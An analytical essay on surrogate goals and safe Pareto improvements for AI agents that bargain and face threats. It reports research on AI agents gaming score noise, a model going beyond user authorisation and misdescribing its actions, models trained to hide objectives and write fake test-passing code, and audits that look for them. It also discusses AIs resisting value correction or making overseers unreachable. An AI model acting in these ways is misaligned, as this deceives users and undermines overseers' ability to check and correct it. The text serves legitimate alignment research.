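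The target was the utility function u(x) = −e^(−0.01x), where *x* is an amount in dollars. An agent with this function values a 50% chance of $100 at about $38, so it should choose the gamble over a certain $37 but not over a certain $39.

To teach this preference, Dhoot and colleagues wrote a short description of a risk-averse character, mostly in the first person. They put it in the prompt of one copy of a model and trained another copy to respond the same way without the description. The training used 960 open-ended situations, from personal finance to grant-making. The main test used menus of options with numerical probabilities, which the training had excluded.

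All four models followed the description when it was in the prompt. After training, the two Gemma models closely matched their prompted copies on the main test, while the two Qwen models improved much less. On tests that changed the form of the decision, such as by putting it inside a larger task or replacing the probabilities with words, the best Qwen versions chose the intended option 90 and 95 per cent of the time, while those trained directly on the menu format did so only 46 to 57 per cent of the time. For Gemma, however, training on the menus worked as well or better. Developers therefore can't assume that a method that works on one model family will work on another.

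The tests of whether goals had the right strength were less encouraging. One test used gambles close to the point of indifference, where an agent needs the right degree of risk aversion to choose correctly. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on all of them. A surrogate goal with the same problem would be too strong. Adding worked examples to the description usually made the models less likely to choose the intended option, so examples may not help to convey an exact strength.

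As a side effect, the training made all four models more likely to prefer immediate rewards to later ones, although their general abilities and most of the other traits tested changed little. A similar shift in a business owner's agent could damage the original goal even when no threat is involved.

Such side effects are hard to foresee. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four models on one value at a time, using 49 values from Anthropic's constitution for its models. They measured how each model's behaviour changed on 66 values from the same document, in scenarios where two values conflict. The similarity between the written descriptions of two values hardly predicted whether training on one would affect the other (a correlation of 0.05). The best measures based on the model's internal activations reached 0.45.

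Baumann recommends a surrogate goal that is independent of the original one. Liu and colleagues' result suggests that a designer can't judge independence from the goals' descriptions. Even a goal about platinum spheres, which seems unrelated to almost any other goal, may be connected to the original goal in a trained model, and the designer can detect this only by examining the model or testing its behaviour.

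### Correcting errors that developers can measure

If developers can measure these errors, better training methods could reduce many of them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for such methods. They chose ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs). For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about half an hour, and checked the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

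For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods they selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents' methods also beat the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers on the seven failures the researchers addressed, though the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 produced about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on these examples raised the early version's alignment score to 65 per cent, close to the released model's 72 per cent.

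A surrogate goal seems well suited to this approach because a developer can measure how closely an agent's responses to surrogate threats match its responses to default threats, and can also test how it behaves when nobody is threatening it. Automated agents could then try hundreds of ways to improve the match without changing anything else. In the kinds of situation the tests cover, this would make the goal less likely to be too weak, too strong or too broad. The variety of tests matters because, in the experiment, methods developed on a single benchmark did not generalise.

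The search can also exploit noise in the scores. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Even without cheating, a search will favour methods that scored well by chance. The match between two rates of giving in is especially noisy when each rate comes from 20 responses, so a developer would need to measure the chosen agent again on new scenarios.

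Two limitations are more serious. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks, and their agents could work only on failures that had a benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could also contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, leaving developers confident in a misaligned system. With a surrogate goal, such an error might be omitting a kind of threat from every test.

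GPT-6.1 Astra shows that known problems can also return. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the model's planned October release after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. Its predecessor had shown less of this deceptive behaviour. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the new model was better at completing difficult tasks, and that OpenAI found it hard to balance this persistence with staying within limits.

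The unreliable behaviour in these tests doesn't show what goals the model has. It might put too much weight on finishing a task, or it might misjudge what a user's permission covers. OpenAI was still planning to investigate the cause. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that several sets of beliefs and goals can predict the same behaviour, and that there may be no fact about which set a system has.

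This case is relevant to surrogate goals because a well-funded developer had trouble improving one trait without weakening a limit on another. Non-interference is also a limit, since the agent should act against the burning of money only in response to a threat. A more persistent agent might ignore this limit more often, so the case suggests that an overly broad surrogate goal is somewhat more likely. However, OpenAI discovered the problem before releasing the model, and a developer with tests for the right behaviour might also catch a faulty surrogate goal before release.

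### Threats that are rare, large and unfamiliar

The threats for which a surrogate goal would be most valuable are the hardest to include in training or tests. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* considers a similar problem with risk aversion, which developers can feasibly train only on small gambles. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained models on gambles with prizes of up to $100 and tested them on far larger ones. When the stakes were astronomically high, the model Qwen3-8B chose the safe option in about 2 per cent of cases before fine-tuning and 70 per cent afterwards. The preference clearly carried over, but not completely. If a surrogate goal fell short by this much, many threateners would return to default threats.

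The behaviour that a surrogate goal has to match may change with the stakes. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), four leading models became more averse to risk as the amounts grew. Claude Opus 5, for example, would give up about 5 per cent of a gamble's average value to avoid the risk when the stakes were lowest, and about 15 per cent when they were $10 million. Refusing a threat is also a gamble, so such a model might give in more readily when it has more to lose.

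Suppose an agent gives in to 40 per cent of default threats that put $1,000 at risk and 70 per cent of those that put $10 million at risk. Its developers train the surrogate goal only on small threats, and the agent learns to give in to surrogate threats 40 per cent of the time whatever the amount. Threateners now target the surrogate goal when they make small threats, but one who can do $10 million of harm does better with the default threat, so the surrogate goal fails where it would have prevented the most damage. Training on a range of amounts would help, as would scaffolding that translates each surrogate threat into a default threat of the right size before the agent responds.

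Larger threats may also involve different things. Dhoot and colleagues gave Gemma models character training on open-ended situations. This made the models clearly more risk-averse about computing time as well as money, but the effect was weaker when lives were at stake. A surrogate goal that works for shopkeepers and advertising might therefore be too weak for an agent responding to threats against people.

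More testing solves only part of this problem. By the usual statistical standards, a developer needs about 1,500 responses to each version of a threat to detect reliably that an agent gives in to the surrogate version 55 per cent of the time and to the original 60 per cent of the time. Collecting that many responses is practical with a language model, but covering enough different threats is harder. If a developer tests 300 threats chosen at random and finds no failures, it can be 95 per cent confident that the agent fails on fewer than about 1 per cent of threats of that kind. That estimate holds only for threats drawn at random in the same way, whereas a threatener chooses its threats deliberately and may come up with a kind that was not in the sample.

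The developer also needs to know how the agent would respond to a large default threat, since that is the standard the surrogate goal has to meet. The developer can't reasonably arrange real threats to thousands of lives, so it would need to simulate them, and an agent may respond differently if it recognises a simulation. The problems Chen and colleagues list for future research include creating realistic tests that a model can't easily recognise as tests. Until such tests exist, a developer may have good measurements of how an agent responds to small threats but only a rough estimate for large ones.

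## Proving the goal to others and keeping it in place

A surrogate goal deflects threats only if it is credible, however precisely the developer has measured it. Oesterheld and colleagues call the goal credible if the threatener trusts the agent to care equally about threats to the surrogate goal and threats to its original goals. The surrogate goal must also still be in place when a threat arrives, which may be after the agent has had many chances to change itself.

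### Real, doubted and pretended goals

When Alice does care about the platinum sphere, Bob threatens to make it if he believes her, and threatens her life if he thinks her new goal is a ruse. Baumann considers the second outcome no worse than having no surrogate goal, because Alice still wants to live and responds to death threats. If Alice only pretends to care about the sphere and Bob believes her, he threatens something she doesn't mind and she can safely refuse. If he doesn't believe her, he threatens her life.

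Alice does best if she only pretends to have the surrogate goal and Bob believes her, which gives Bob a reason to doubt her. In the earlier constructed example, where the agent gives in to 60 per cent of threats, the principal loses 46 on average without a surrogate goal and 6 with a real one that threateners believe in. If the goal is pretended but they believe in it, the agent refuses every surrogate threat and the principal loses nothing. Being believed is therefore worth 40 to an honest principal and 46 to a dishonest one, so expensive gestures are poor evidence that the goal is real. Alice could buy up platinum to show how much she cares about it, but a pretender would be willing to spend even more.

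Threateners can eventually detect a pretended surrogate goal if they share records of how the agent responds. An agent that gives in to surrogate threats 60 per cent of the time would refuse five in a row only about 1 per cent of the time, so a handful of refusals is enough to expose an agent that never gives in. Distinguishing a rate of 60 per cent from one of 50 would take roughly 200 responses. Threateners also have no record to share until someone is willing to make the first surrogate threats.

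Even a small doubt about the surrogate goal can stop a threatener from switching to surrogate threats. Suppose a default threat succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and the threatener gains 10 from a concession and loses 5 by carrying out the threat. The default threat is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4. If the threatener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the surrogate goal is fake, it expects a surrogate threat to succeed only 54 per cent of the time. It will switch only if it loses about 3 or less by carrying out the surrogate threat, so the default loss must be at least 1.6 times the surrogate loss. If its doubt exceeds one third, it won't switch even if it loses nothing by carrying out the surrogate threat. Reducing the loss to 3 also benefits threateners who had no doubts, since a surrogate threat is then worth about 4.8 to them. Weak proof therefore weakens the principal's bargaining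 position even when the surrogate goal itself is perfect.

### Why good conduct proves nothing

Observers usually infer an agent's values from its behavior, which Baumann sees as a source of conflict between credibility and non-interference. Behavior is informative only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than another. If Alice behaves the same with and without the platinum goal, Bob can watch her for years without changing his estimate of whether she has it. But he constantly sees evidence that she wants to live, so he threatens her life.

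Baumann suggests that an agent might make its surrogate goal believable by putting a small amount of its resources towards it, even if this somewhat sets back its original goal. This could convince an observer who assumes that agents simply pursue what they value, but it is less likely to convince one who has considered that the agent might be pretending, for the reason given above.

The agent's behaviour under threat is better evidence, because non-interference doesn't restrict that behaviour. The business owner could let anyone send his agent practice threats and count its concessions. But the agent might recognise the practice threats and respond differently to real ones, so the rival would still want to know why the agent responds as it does.

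Baumann also thinks that Alice has strong incentives to keep her new goal secret after adopting it, since people who learn of it could make threats about platinum. He concludes that it is easier to announce the change before making it. The incentive for secrecy seems weaker if the goal has the right strength. If Bob didn't know about the platinum goal, he would threaten Alice's life instead, which she minds just as much. Secrecy would help her only against people who can make a sphere but can't credibly threaten to kill her. The problem is even smaller with an AI agent, because the principal can make the announcement and wants threateners to hear it.

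### Inspecting the agent instead

Baumann hopes that advanced AI will remove the conflict between credibility and non-interference. Developers might build systems whose goals are visible to everyone, or a threatener might run a faithful simulation of the target agent to see how it responds to any threat. But the threatener could also use the simulation to try thousands of demands and choose the one that extracts the most, so the agent's principal would have reason to limit access to the simulation.

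Research on auditing gives some idea of what inspection can do now. In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, teams examined a language model without knowing what its developers had trained it to do. The model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its work was scored, and it had been trained to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to a later and larger study, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *AuditBench* used 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it, and all were then trained not to confess.

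An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each target model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It guessed correctly in 35.5 per cent of runs using ordinary chat and in 58 per cent using the best tool, which has a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text rather than as a conversation. The hardest targets were models that had learned from conversations and then received the more effective of two kinds of training against confession. The investigator succeeded in only 22.2 per cent of runs on average with these models, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about 2 percentage points.

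Tools that read or alter a model's internal activations had mixed results, though they would seem the most promising way to see a goal directly. They raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but did slightly worse than ordinary chat on models that had been trained more effectively not to confess. One tool, which pushes the model's activations towards honesty, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent, partly because models often admitted to misalignment that they didn't have. A threatener therefore can't rely on a model's confession that it cares about platinum, even if one of these tools produced the confession.

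Checking a surrogate goal is easier than these audits in one respect. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often had useful evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis. In one case, a tool pointed to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and didn't discover that the model was writing fake solutions to pass tests. The business owner tells his rival what his agent is supposed to care about, so she only has to confirm that it does.

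She also has to rule out hidden exceptions, and the audit results on this are discouraging. A dishonest owner could give his agent a real aversion to burned money that disappears when a particular rival makes the threat, or when the demand exceeds a certain sum. One of the models in AuditBench had a similar hidden condition. It gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. With a tool that makes the model write the user's side of a conversation, which produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Hidden conditions can therefore be detected, but only if the investigator knows which tool to use.

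Another shortcoming is that the audits measured only whether the investigator could name the behaviour. A threatener also needs to know how strong the surrogate goal is.

The investigator in these tests was a fairly small model, and better ones will probably do better. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that their models may be unusually easy to audit, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's internal representations. This may help with surrogate goals, because an honest principal could fine-tune the goal into a model and show an inspector the model before and after, so the inspector would only have to examine the difference. The two sides would still need an inspector they both trust, and the rival would need assurance that the principal is using the model the inspector saw.

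### Reasons to drop the goal

Even if an agent has the goal and others believe it, the agent might not keep it. Yudkowsky's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* discusses AI designs that could go wrong in ways worse than killing everyone. One possible safeguard is to make the AI believe that the worst possible event is someone writing a certain meaningless string on paper. If a hardware fault reversed the AI's goals, it would fill the universe with harmless pieces of paper. Extortionists would also threaten to write the string instead of threatening people.

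Yudkowsky argues that this wouldn't work, because the AI would notice that nobody would write the string if its own goals didn't mention it. The AI's best way to prevent the event is therefore to build a successor that doesn't care about it. Baumann accepts that a surrogate goal creates such an incentive, and adds that the agent may want to adopt yet another surrogate goal, because once Alice cares about platinum spheres, threats to make them are terrible for her.

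The agent is usually much more tempted to replace the surrogate goal than to delete it. In the constructed example, suppose the agent loses 100 from an executed surrogate threat, as it does from an executed default threat. By its current values, it loses 46 on average if it keeps the surrogate goal. If it deletes the goal, threateners return to default threats and it still loses 46. If it adopts a new surrogate goal that is meaningless by its current values, it loses only 6. The agent gains from deleting the goal if the goal attracts threats that nobody would otherwise have made, or if the goal is so strong that the agent minds its violation much more than anything a threatener could have done to the original goal. Yudkowsky's example is of the second kind, because the string is the worst event that the AI can conceive of. The agent has little reason to delete a surrogate goal that is no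 stronger than necessary.

Replacing one surrogate goal with another would not necessarily harm the principal, who also loses nothing when someone carries out a threat against the new goal. But each new goal needs the right strength, and the agent has to prove it to threateners again. The original goal stays the same, so a threatener who tires of checking the latest surrogate goal can always threaten the original instead.

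Yudkowsky mentions what he calls a patch to the patch, which is to choan event that would happen at least once anyway, so that the AI wants its successor to keep preventing it. The surrogate goal would need a small enough weight that the AI spends only a little effort on prevention. This gives the AI some reason to keep the goal, but not always enough, since it could still prefer to delete the goal if threats would cause many more such events than occur naturally. The patch also conflicts with non-interference, because it requires the AI to act on its surrogate goal when nobody is threatening it. Some interference might be worth accepting, because an AI that makes a modest effort to stop money from burning has a reason to keep caring about it and gives observers some evidence that it does.

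### Baumann's replies

Baumann suggests that Alice could care intrinsically about keeping her modified values. She would then resist replacing the platinum goal even though replacing it would spare her some losses. He admits that it isn't clear how to implement this. Making it impossible for her to change her values would also prevent changes for good reasons that nobody has thought of yet. The preference for keeping her values also has to be strong enough to outweigh the losses she expects to avoid by switching.

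For an AI system, the remedy has a drawback that Alice doesn't face. Developers want to be able to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong, and an AI that cares intrinsically about keeping its values has a reason to resist correction. An exception for changes that the principal approves would reduce this problem. It also suggests that the principal could keep the goal in place. An executed surrogate threat does no harm by the principal's values, so the principal has no reason to remove or replace the goal.

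Baumann's other reply concerns updateless decision theory, under which an agent chooses the best overall policy for what to do in every situation and then follows it. If the best policy for staying alive and making money includes taking platinum threats seriously, Alice takes them seriously without coming to care about platinum, so she has no new goal to delete.

This answers Yudkowsky's objection, but the developer now has to instil a way of making decisions instead of a goal. When Bob threatens to make a sphere, Alice knows that the sphere wouldn't harm her and that paying him would cost her money, but her policy requires her to pay sometimes anyway. Bob has to believe that she will, and he has the same reasons as before to suspect that she is pretending. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda therefore treats a decision to follow this theory from now on as a commitment in its own right.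 An updateless agent might also conclude that some other policy, such as refusing all threats, is even better. The theory doesn't close the justification gap described earlier.

A triggered goal may avoid some of the instability. Baumann notes in a footnote that Alice seems to have no incentive to remove the trigger while she still follows her original goals. This is plausible if her values change only when somebody threatens her, because until then she cares only about her original goals, which the trigger protects. But Baumann also describes a triggered goal as a standing dislike of spheres that result from threats. An agent with that dislike already minds future surrogate threats, so it has the usual reason to look for a replacement. Both versions would respond to Bob in the same way, so a developer who tested only responses to threats could not tell them apart.

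### Rules against changing values

A developer could prevent an agent from dropping its surrogate goal by forbidding it to change its values without human approval. Many developers would want such a rule anyway, to stop an aligned system from becoming misaligned. The rule protects a surrogate goal that the agent has from the start, but if nobody has thought of surrogate goals by then, it can prevent the agent from ever adopting one.

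The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this implementation lock-out. It proposes an exception for surrogate goals when checking with humans is impossible, and expects this to preserve the option of a safe Pareto improvement with minimal risk of misalignment.

The exception is probably too narrow to be much use. In the agenda's example, a war between AIs kills everyone who could approve the change, so the exception takes effect only after the war it would have been most valuable to prevent. More often, people would be alive but too slow to respond, or the threatener would control the means of reaching them. Widening the exception to cover these cases would increase the risk, because a misaligned AI could then describe almost any emergency as a reason to change its own values. An AI that wanted such a change would even have an incentive to make its overseers unreachable.

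It may be safer for developers to approve a particular surrogate goal in advance. They could specify the new goal, its strength and the conditions for adopting it. The AI would then only have to judge whether those conditions held, rather than decide for itself what counts as a surrogate goal. But the developers would have to specify and test the goal before they knew what threats the AI would face.

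Besides rules about values, there are other ways an early system could lose the option of an SPI, and the Center on Long-Term Risk plans to collect them in a checklist for developers and AI systems. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, describes a workflow for testing whether current models behave in ways that would rule out SPIs, and gives a rough account of what should count as a clear failure. The Center's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that the organisation has very limited capacity for this work.

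### Demanding more because failure is cheaper

An agent that expects an SPI to soften the consequences of failure may demand more, just as people with insurance sometimes take more risks. Others may then refuse to take part in the SPI. The agenda describes two conditions that could reassure them.

Participation independence means that an agent makes the same demand it would have made if its counterpart had not taken part in the SPI. Foreknowledge independence means that it makes the same demand it would have made if it had known from the start that its counterpart would not take part. Both conditions also require that the SPI itself leave each agent's demand unchanged.

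An agent can satisfy participation independence but violate foreknowledge independence. Suppose two AIs are dividing a resource, and each can agree to accept the result of a simulated war if negotiations fail. One expects the other to agree, so it commits to demanding 60 per cent. It keeps to this demand whether or not the other takes part, so it meets the first condition. But it would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known that the other would not take part, so it fails the second. If the other AI does not take part and demands 50 per cent, the demands add up to 110 per cent and the two fight a real war. Without any SPI, they would have split the resource evenly.

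Participation independence protects a counterpart deciding whether to take part, because taking part can't make its position worse. Together with some assumptions about the agents' beliefs, this is enough for each agent to prefer an SPI when they commit simultaneously. Foreknowledge independence protects against the harm in the example, where the mere prospect of an SPI makes conflict with outsiders more likely. According to the agenda, the precise argument for requiring foreknowledge independence is less clear, though some researchers consider it important.

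Both conditions concern what an agent would have done in circumstances that did not occur, which is hard to verify. But if a principal gives its agent a surrogate goal and then leaves all the bargaining to the agent, the counterpart might only need to verify the change of goal, because the agent is as averse to a surrogate threat as to a default threat and so has no reason to demand more than before. The agenda lists this as an open question. If verifying the change is enough, control over an agent's goals would make the agent easier to trust, an advantage over methods that leave the goals alone.

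The order of decisions then matters. If the owner adopts the surrogate goal first, the agent that decides how hard to bargain has a stake in the coming threats. If the owner sets the demands first, knowing that the surrogate goal will protect him, he has no such stake and is freer to be stubborn. The agenda therefore says that surrogate goals arguably work only if they come before any other bargaining commitments. If so, developers who wait to see whether threats become a problem may adopt them too late.

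### When everyone knows about surrogate goals

In practice, a principal makes many decisions before delegating, and may make them differently because surrogate goals exist. The agenda quotes an example from Oesterheld, who imagines planning to hand his resources to an AI in 20 years. It would be a problem, he says, if knowing that he would use surrogate goals changed how he trained his AI systems in the meantime.

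The business owner's case shows how this could go wrong. Suppose that, before adopting the surrogate goal, he replaces his agent with one that gives in to 40 per cent of threats instead of 60. The new agent treats surrogate and default threats alike, so it is still concession-equivalent. If his rival makes surrogate threats, he now loses 4 on average instead of 6. With the payoffs used above, where she gains 10 from a concession and loses 5 by executing a threat, a threat is worth only about 1 to her instead of 4. If she foresees this, she may commit to ignoring surrogate goals, so that he has a reason to keep the agent that gives in more often. But if he has already switched, his new agent faces default threats, and he loses 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 100 = 64 on average. Without surrogate goals, he would have kept his original agent and lost only 46.

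The owner might notice that tougher agents now bring better results and keep them, without intending to take advantage of the surrogate goal. In a market with many firms, competition could select for tougher agents without anyone noticing why. This is a serious objection because the formal guarantee only covers how given agents play the changed game, not whether principals choose different agents once SPIs are common.

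Some SPIs are less exposed to this objection. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example based on Chicken in which the players can commit to pay one another. A crash changes from −9 to −2 for each player, winning stays at 5, losing rises from 1 to 3, and mutual swerving from 3 to 4. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. The players' real incentives within the game are therefore the same as before, and a player who would gain by being tougher in the new game would also have gained in the old one. With a surrogate goal, only the agent's incentives stay the same. The principal still loses something by giving in but no longer loses anything when a threat is carried out. (Even in the Chicken example, halving the stakes may tempt a player who is also trying to build a reputation elsewhere.)

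A possible reply is that the owner should commit both to treating the two kinds of threat equally and to having his agent give in as often as it would have if surrogate threats had never existed. A rival who believed this would have no reason to avoid surrogate threats, and the owner could build a reputation for keeping this commitment. But it is hard to say what his agent would have been like in that world, especially once surrogate goals have been in use for years and have influenced which agents everyone builds.

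Delegation avoids the difficulty when an agent adopts a surrogate goal and makes all its later decisions with its new values. It also works reasonably well for an isolated dispute, if the principal uses its usual agent and can't give that agent new instructions. It works less well for a company that releases a new model every few months, since the company can choose a tougher bargainer with each release.

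Before giving a model a surrogate goal, developers could measure how often it gives in to threats, as Oesterheld and colleagues did. Publishing this baseline early would make the commitment easier to check, because threateners could compare later models with it. The baseline would become outdated as the agent's circumstances changed, and a developer who already planned to use surrogate goals could have made the original model more resistant to threats before measuring it. The baseline is therefore most convincing if recorded before surrogate goals have begun to affect how anyone trains their agents.

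## Methods that need less control over the agent's goals

Most of the difficulties with surrogate goals come from giving an agent a new goal and making sure the agent keeps it. But an SPI only has to change how agents bargain, which is possible without making them value anything new. Several designs leave the agent's goals unchanged, though they all need control over something else, which isn't always easier to get.

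### Matching responses without a changed goal

A concession-equivalent policy is the design closest to a surrogate goal, and an agent can follow it without caring about the surrogate outcome. The three-step scaffold that rewrites threats to burn money can produce such a policy, and so can a plain rule about how to respond.

The designer then only has to control what the agent does when a surrogate threat arrives. The business owner's agent can be indifferent to burning banknotes the rest of the time, so it has no reason to campaign against art installations. It also has no reason to rewrite its values to escape threats about money, because it doesn't mind such threats.

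This indifference is also the main weakness. When a rival threatens to burn $100, the agent knows that the fire would not harm its principal and that giving in would lose him the market. The better the agent understands his interests, the more reason it has to refuse, so it must follow a rule even when its own judgement is to refuse.

The scaffold avoids this conflict by hiding the real threat from the model that decides how to respond. A capable agent might still learn that its designers use such a system. If it worked out that nine in ten of the threats it reads are translations of harmless ones, it might treat every threat as one-tenth as serious. It would still respond to both kinds alike, but it would refuse more genuine default threats from people who had never heard of the system.

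A matching policy also makes the agent refuse both kinds of threat at the same rate without setting that rate, so the principal can still gain from an agent that refuses both more often. An agent that minded the burning would be worse off by its own goals if it refused more often, but an agent with only the policy would lose nothing. The designer therefore has to fix the rate externally, for example by keeping a frozen copy of the original agent to answer the translated threats. Over time, the copy will become a worse guide to what an up-to-date agent would have done.

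### Simulated conflict

Two countries that would otherwise fight can agree to accept the result of a simulated war. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat and counting coup as historical precedents, but warns that the disanalogies are important. Counting coup was a practice of Native American peoples of the Great Plains in which a warrior won honour by touching an enemy and getting away.

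The obvious thing to control is whether the loser honours the result of a simulated war. Suppose a territory is worth 100 to each country, and the first country would win a real war with probability 0.4 but suffer damage worth 20 by fighting. A real war is then worth 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20 to it, and the simulation is worth 40. If it loses the simulation through luck, such as the weather on a simulated morning, its chance of winning a real war is still 0.4, so fighting is worth 20 and keeping its word is worth nothing. If it loses because it is weaker, it has learned that it would almost certainly lose a real war too, so fighting would only bring the damage of 20. The loser therefore has more reason to honour a simulation when the result depends on strength than when it depends on luck.

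If the war would cost more than 40, the country has no reason to fight after losing the simulation, even if luck decided the result. But it would have had no reason to fight without the simulation either, unless it had committed to fighting. Countries or AIs whose commitments could lead them into such a war could presumably use the same commitment methods to bind themselves to the simulation's result.

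Both sides also have to bargain as though a real war would follow if talks failed, which is harder to arrange. Suppose each country has an even chance of winning, so that war is worth 30 to each, and a weak negotiator would have settled for 35. If failed talks lead instead to a simulation worth 50 to each, the weak negotiator has no reason to accept 35. Its rival would have received 65 from the settlement but now expects 50, so the rival is better off rejecting the simulation. An agent whose goals haven't changed has to negotiate as if people would die if the talks failed, even though it knows they won't.

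The parties must also trust the simulator. A country whose strength depends on a secret weapon would have to reveal it to the simulator, or lose a contest it would have won.

Simulation works well for disputes over something the winner can receive, but badly for extortion. A simulated advertising campaign does not harm the business owner, and his rival gains nothing by winning it. Without some further commitment, he would refuse every demand and she would have no use for the arrangement.

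### Renegotiation programs

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, studies agents that submit computer programs to act for them. Each program can read the other's source code before acting. Smart contracts come close to this idealisation, as would national climate laws that take effect only if other countries pass matching ones.

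A renegotiation program contains an ordinary bargaining strategy, the default, and a procedure for use when the defaults end badly. In simplified form, it works like this:

```
if the other program does not renegotiate:
    follow my default strategy
else:
    work out the outcome of the two default strategies
    if both programs propose the same improvement on it:
        carry out my part of the improvement
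    else:
        carry out my part of the default outcome
```

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives an example in which agents A and B negotiate over the values of a successor AI. By default, A demands a 50 per cent share for its own values no matter what, while B demands 80 per cent and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands are incompatible, so B triggers the device. If both use renegotiation programs, they make the same demands, but after the refusal each proposes that they both attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. Because the proposals match, they do this instead. They are still in conflict, and neither has changed its view of what is fair, but both are better off than if B had triggered the device.

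Adding the procedure to an existing strategy seems to carry little risk. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, or proposes a different improvement, the agent gets the same outcome as it would under its default strategy. If the proposals match, it does better. This reasoning fails only if others treat an agent worse because it is willing to renegotiate.

#### Choosing among improvements

However, the proposals have to match, and there may be many possible improvements. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the SPI selection problem. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé illustrate it with two AI assistants scheduling a meeting for their principals. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Each assistant may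 insist on its principal's favourite slot because it expects the other to yield. If each also proposes that slot as the remedy, the proposals don't match and there is still no meeting.

Their solution is for each program to propose a set of acceptable outcomes. The first assistant might accept slots 1 and 3, and the second slots 2 and 3. Slot 3 is in both sets, so the meeting takes place. If the sets share several outcomes, a rule picks one of them, but never one that is worse for both assistants than another shared outcome. The programs must use the same rule. An agent that dislikes a rule can adjust its set to compensate, so agreeing on one is more like agreeing on a programming language than like bargaining.

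An agent must be careful about what it adds to its set. Suppose the assistants would otherwise agree on a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of slot 1 and a 40 per cent chance of no meeting, worth 1.8 to the first principal and 0.6 to the second. If the first assistant also offered slot 3, the rule might choose it, and its principal's payoff would fall to 1. The assistant can instead offer a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of slot 1 and a 60 per cent chance of slot 3, which keeps the first principal's payoff at 1.8 and raises the second's to 1. To make offers like this, the program must take into account what the other program would accept.

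#### The guarantee

The main result is that, under certain assumptions, no agent ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands. More exactly, each agent gets at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. An outcome is efficient if no party can be made better off without making another worse off. In the scheduling example, this lowest payoff is 1 for each principal. The proof shows that an agent never expects to lose by adding suitable outcomes at this level to its set, and it assumes that an indifferent agent will add them.

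The guarantee is valuable when conflict would be much worse than full concession. If two agents are dividing a resource worth 100 and conflict would leave each at −40, the guarantee spares both that loss, because full concession is worth 0. They may still both end up with nothing, although an even split would have given them 50 each. If conflict is worth 20 to each side, as for the first country above, it is already better than full concession and the guarantee adds nothing.

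The guaranteed level can't be raised much further without stronger assumptions. If an agent offered its counterpart a fallback better than what the counterpart would get by conceding fully, the counterpart would have a reason to hold out. Repeated rounds of renegotiation don't necessarily help either. If each side expects the other to offer almost everything in the last round, both make tiny concessions until then and finish barely above the guaranteed level.

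In extortion, changing the target's goal can protect its principal better than the guarantee does. In Clifton's toy game, the guarantee would reduce the target's loss from an executed threat from 10 to 5 and the threatener's from 2 to nothing, as would happen if the target destroyed the 5 that it had refused to hand over. With a surrogate goal, the principal loses nothing after a refusal. A threatener would be unwise to agree to this with a target whose goals are unchanged, because the target could then refuse every demand without losing anything. It can agree to this with a target that has a surrogate goal, because that target still wants to avoid the surrogate threat being carried out.

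#### The assumptions

The result assumes that the agents commit simultaneously, so none can influence the others by announcing its program first. If they moved in sequence, an agent's choice to renegotiate might also reveal something about its position. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports unpublished work in which the core argument doesn't seem to need simultaneity, but the Center wants to check this more carefully.

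It also assumes that each agent is certain that no counterpart, including one that opts out, will punish it for being willing to renegotiate or for offering the fallback. The usual defence is that punishment would be pointless if A offers a fallback only to counterparts that don't bargain harder against it. But agents may rely on crude signals. A counterpart that doesn't use SPIs might take a willingness to renegotiate as a sign of softness, and demand more from anyone who shows it.

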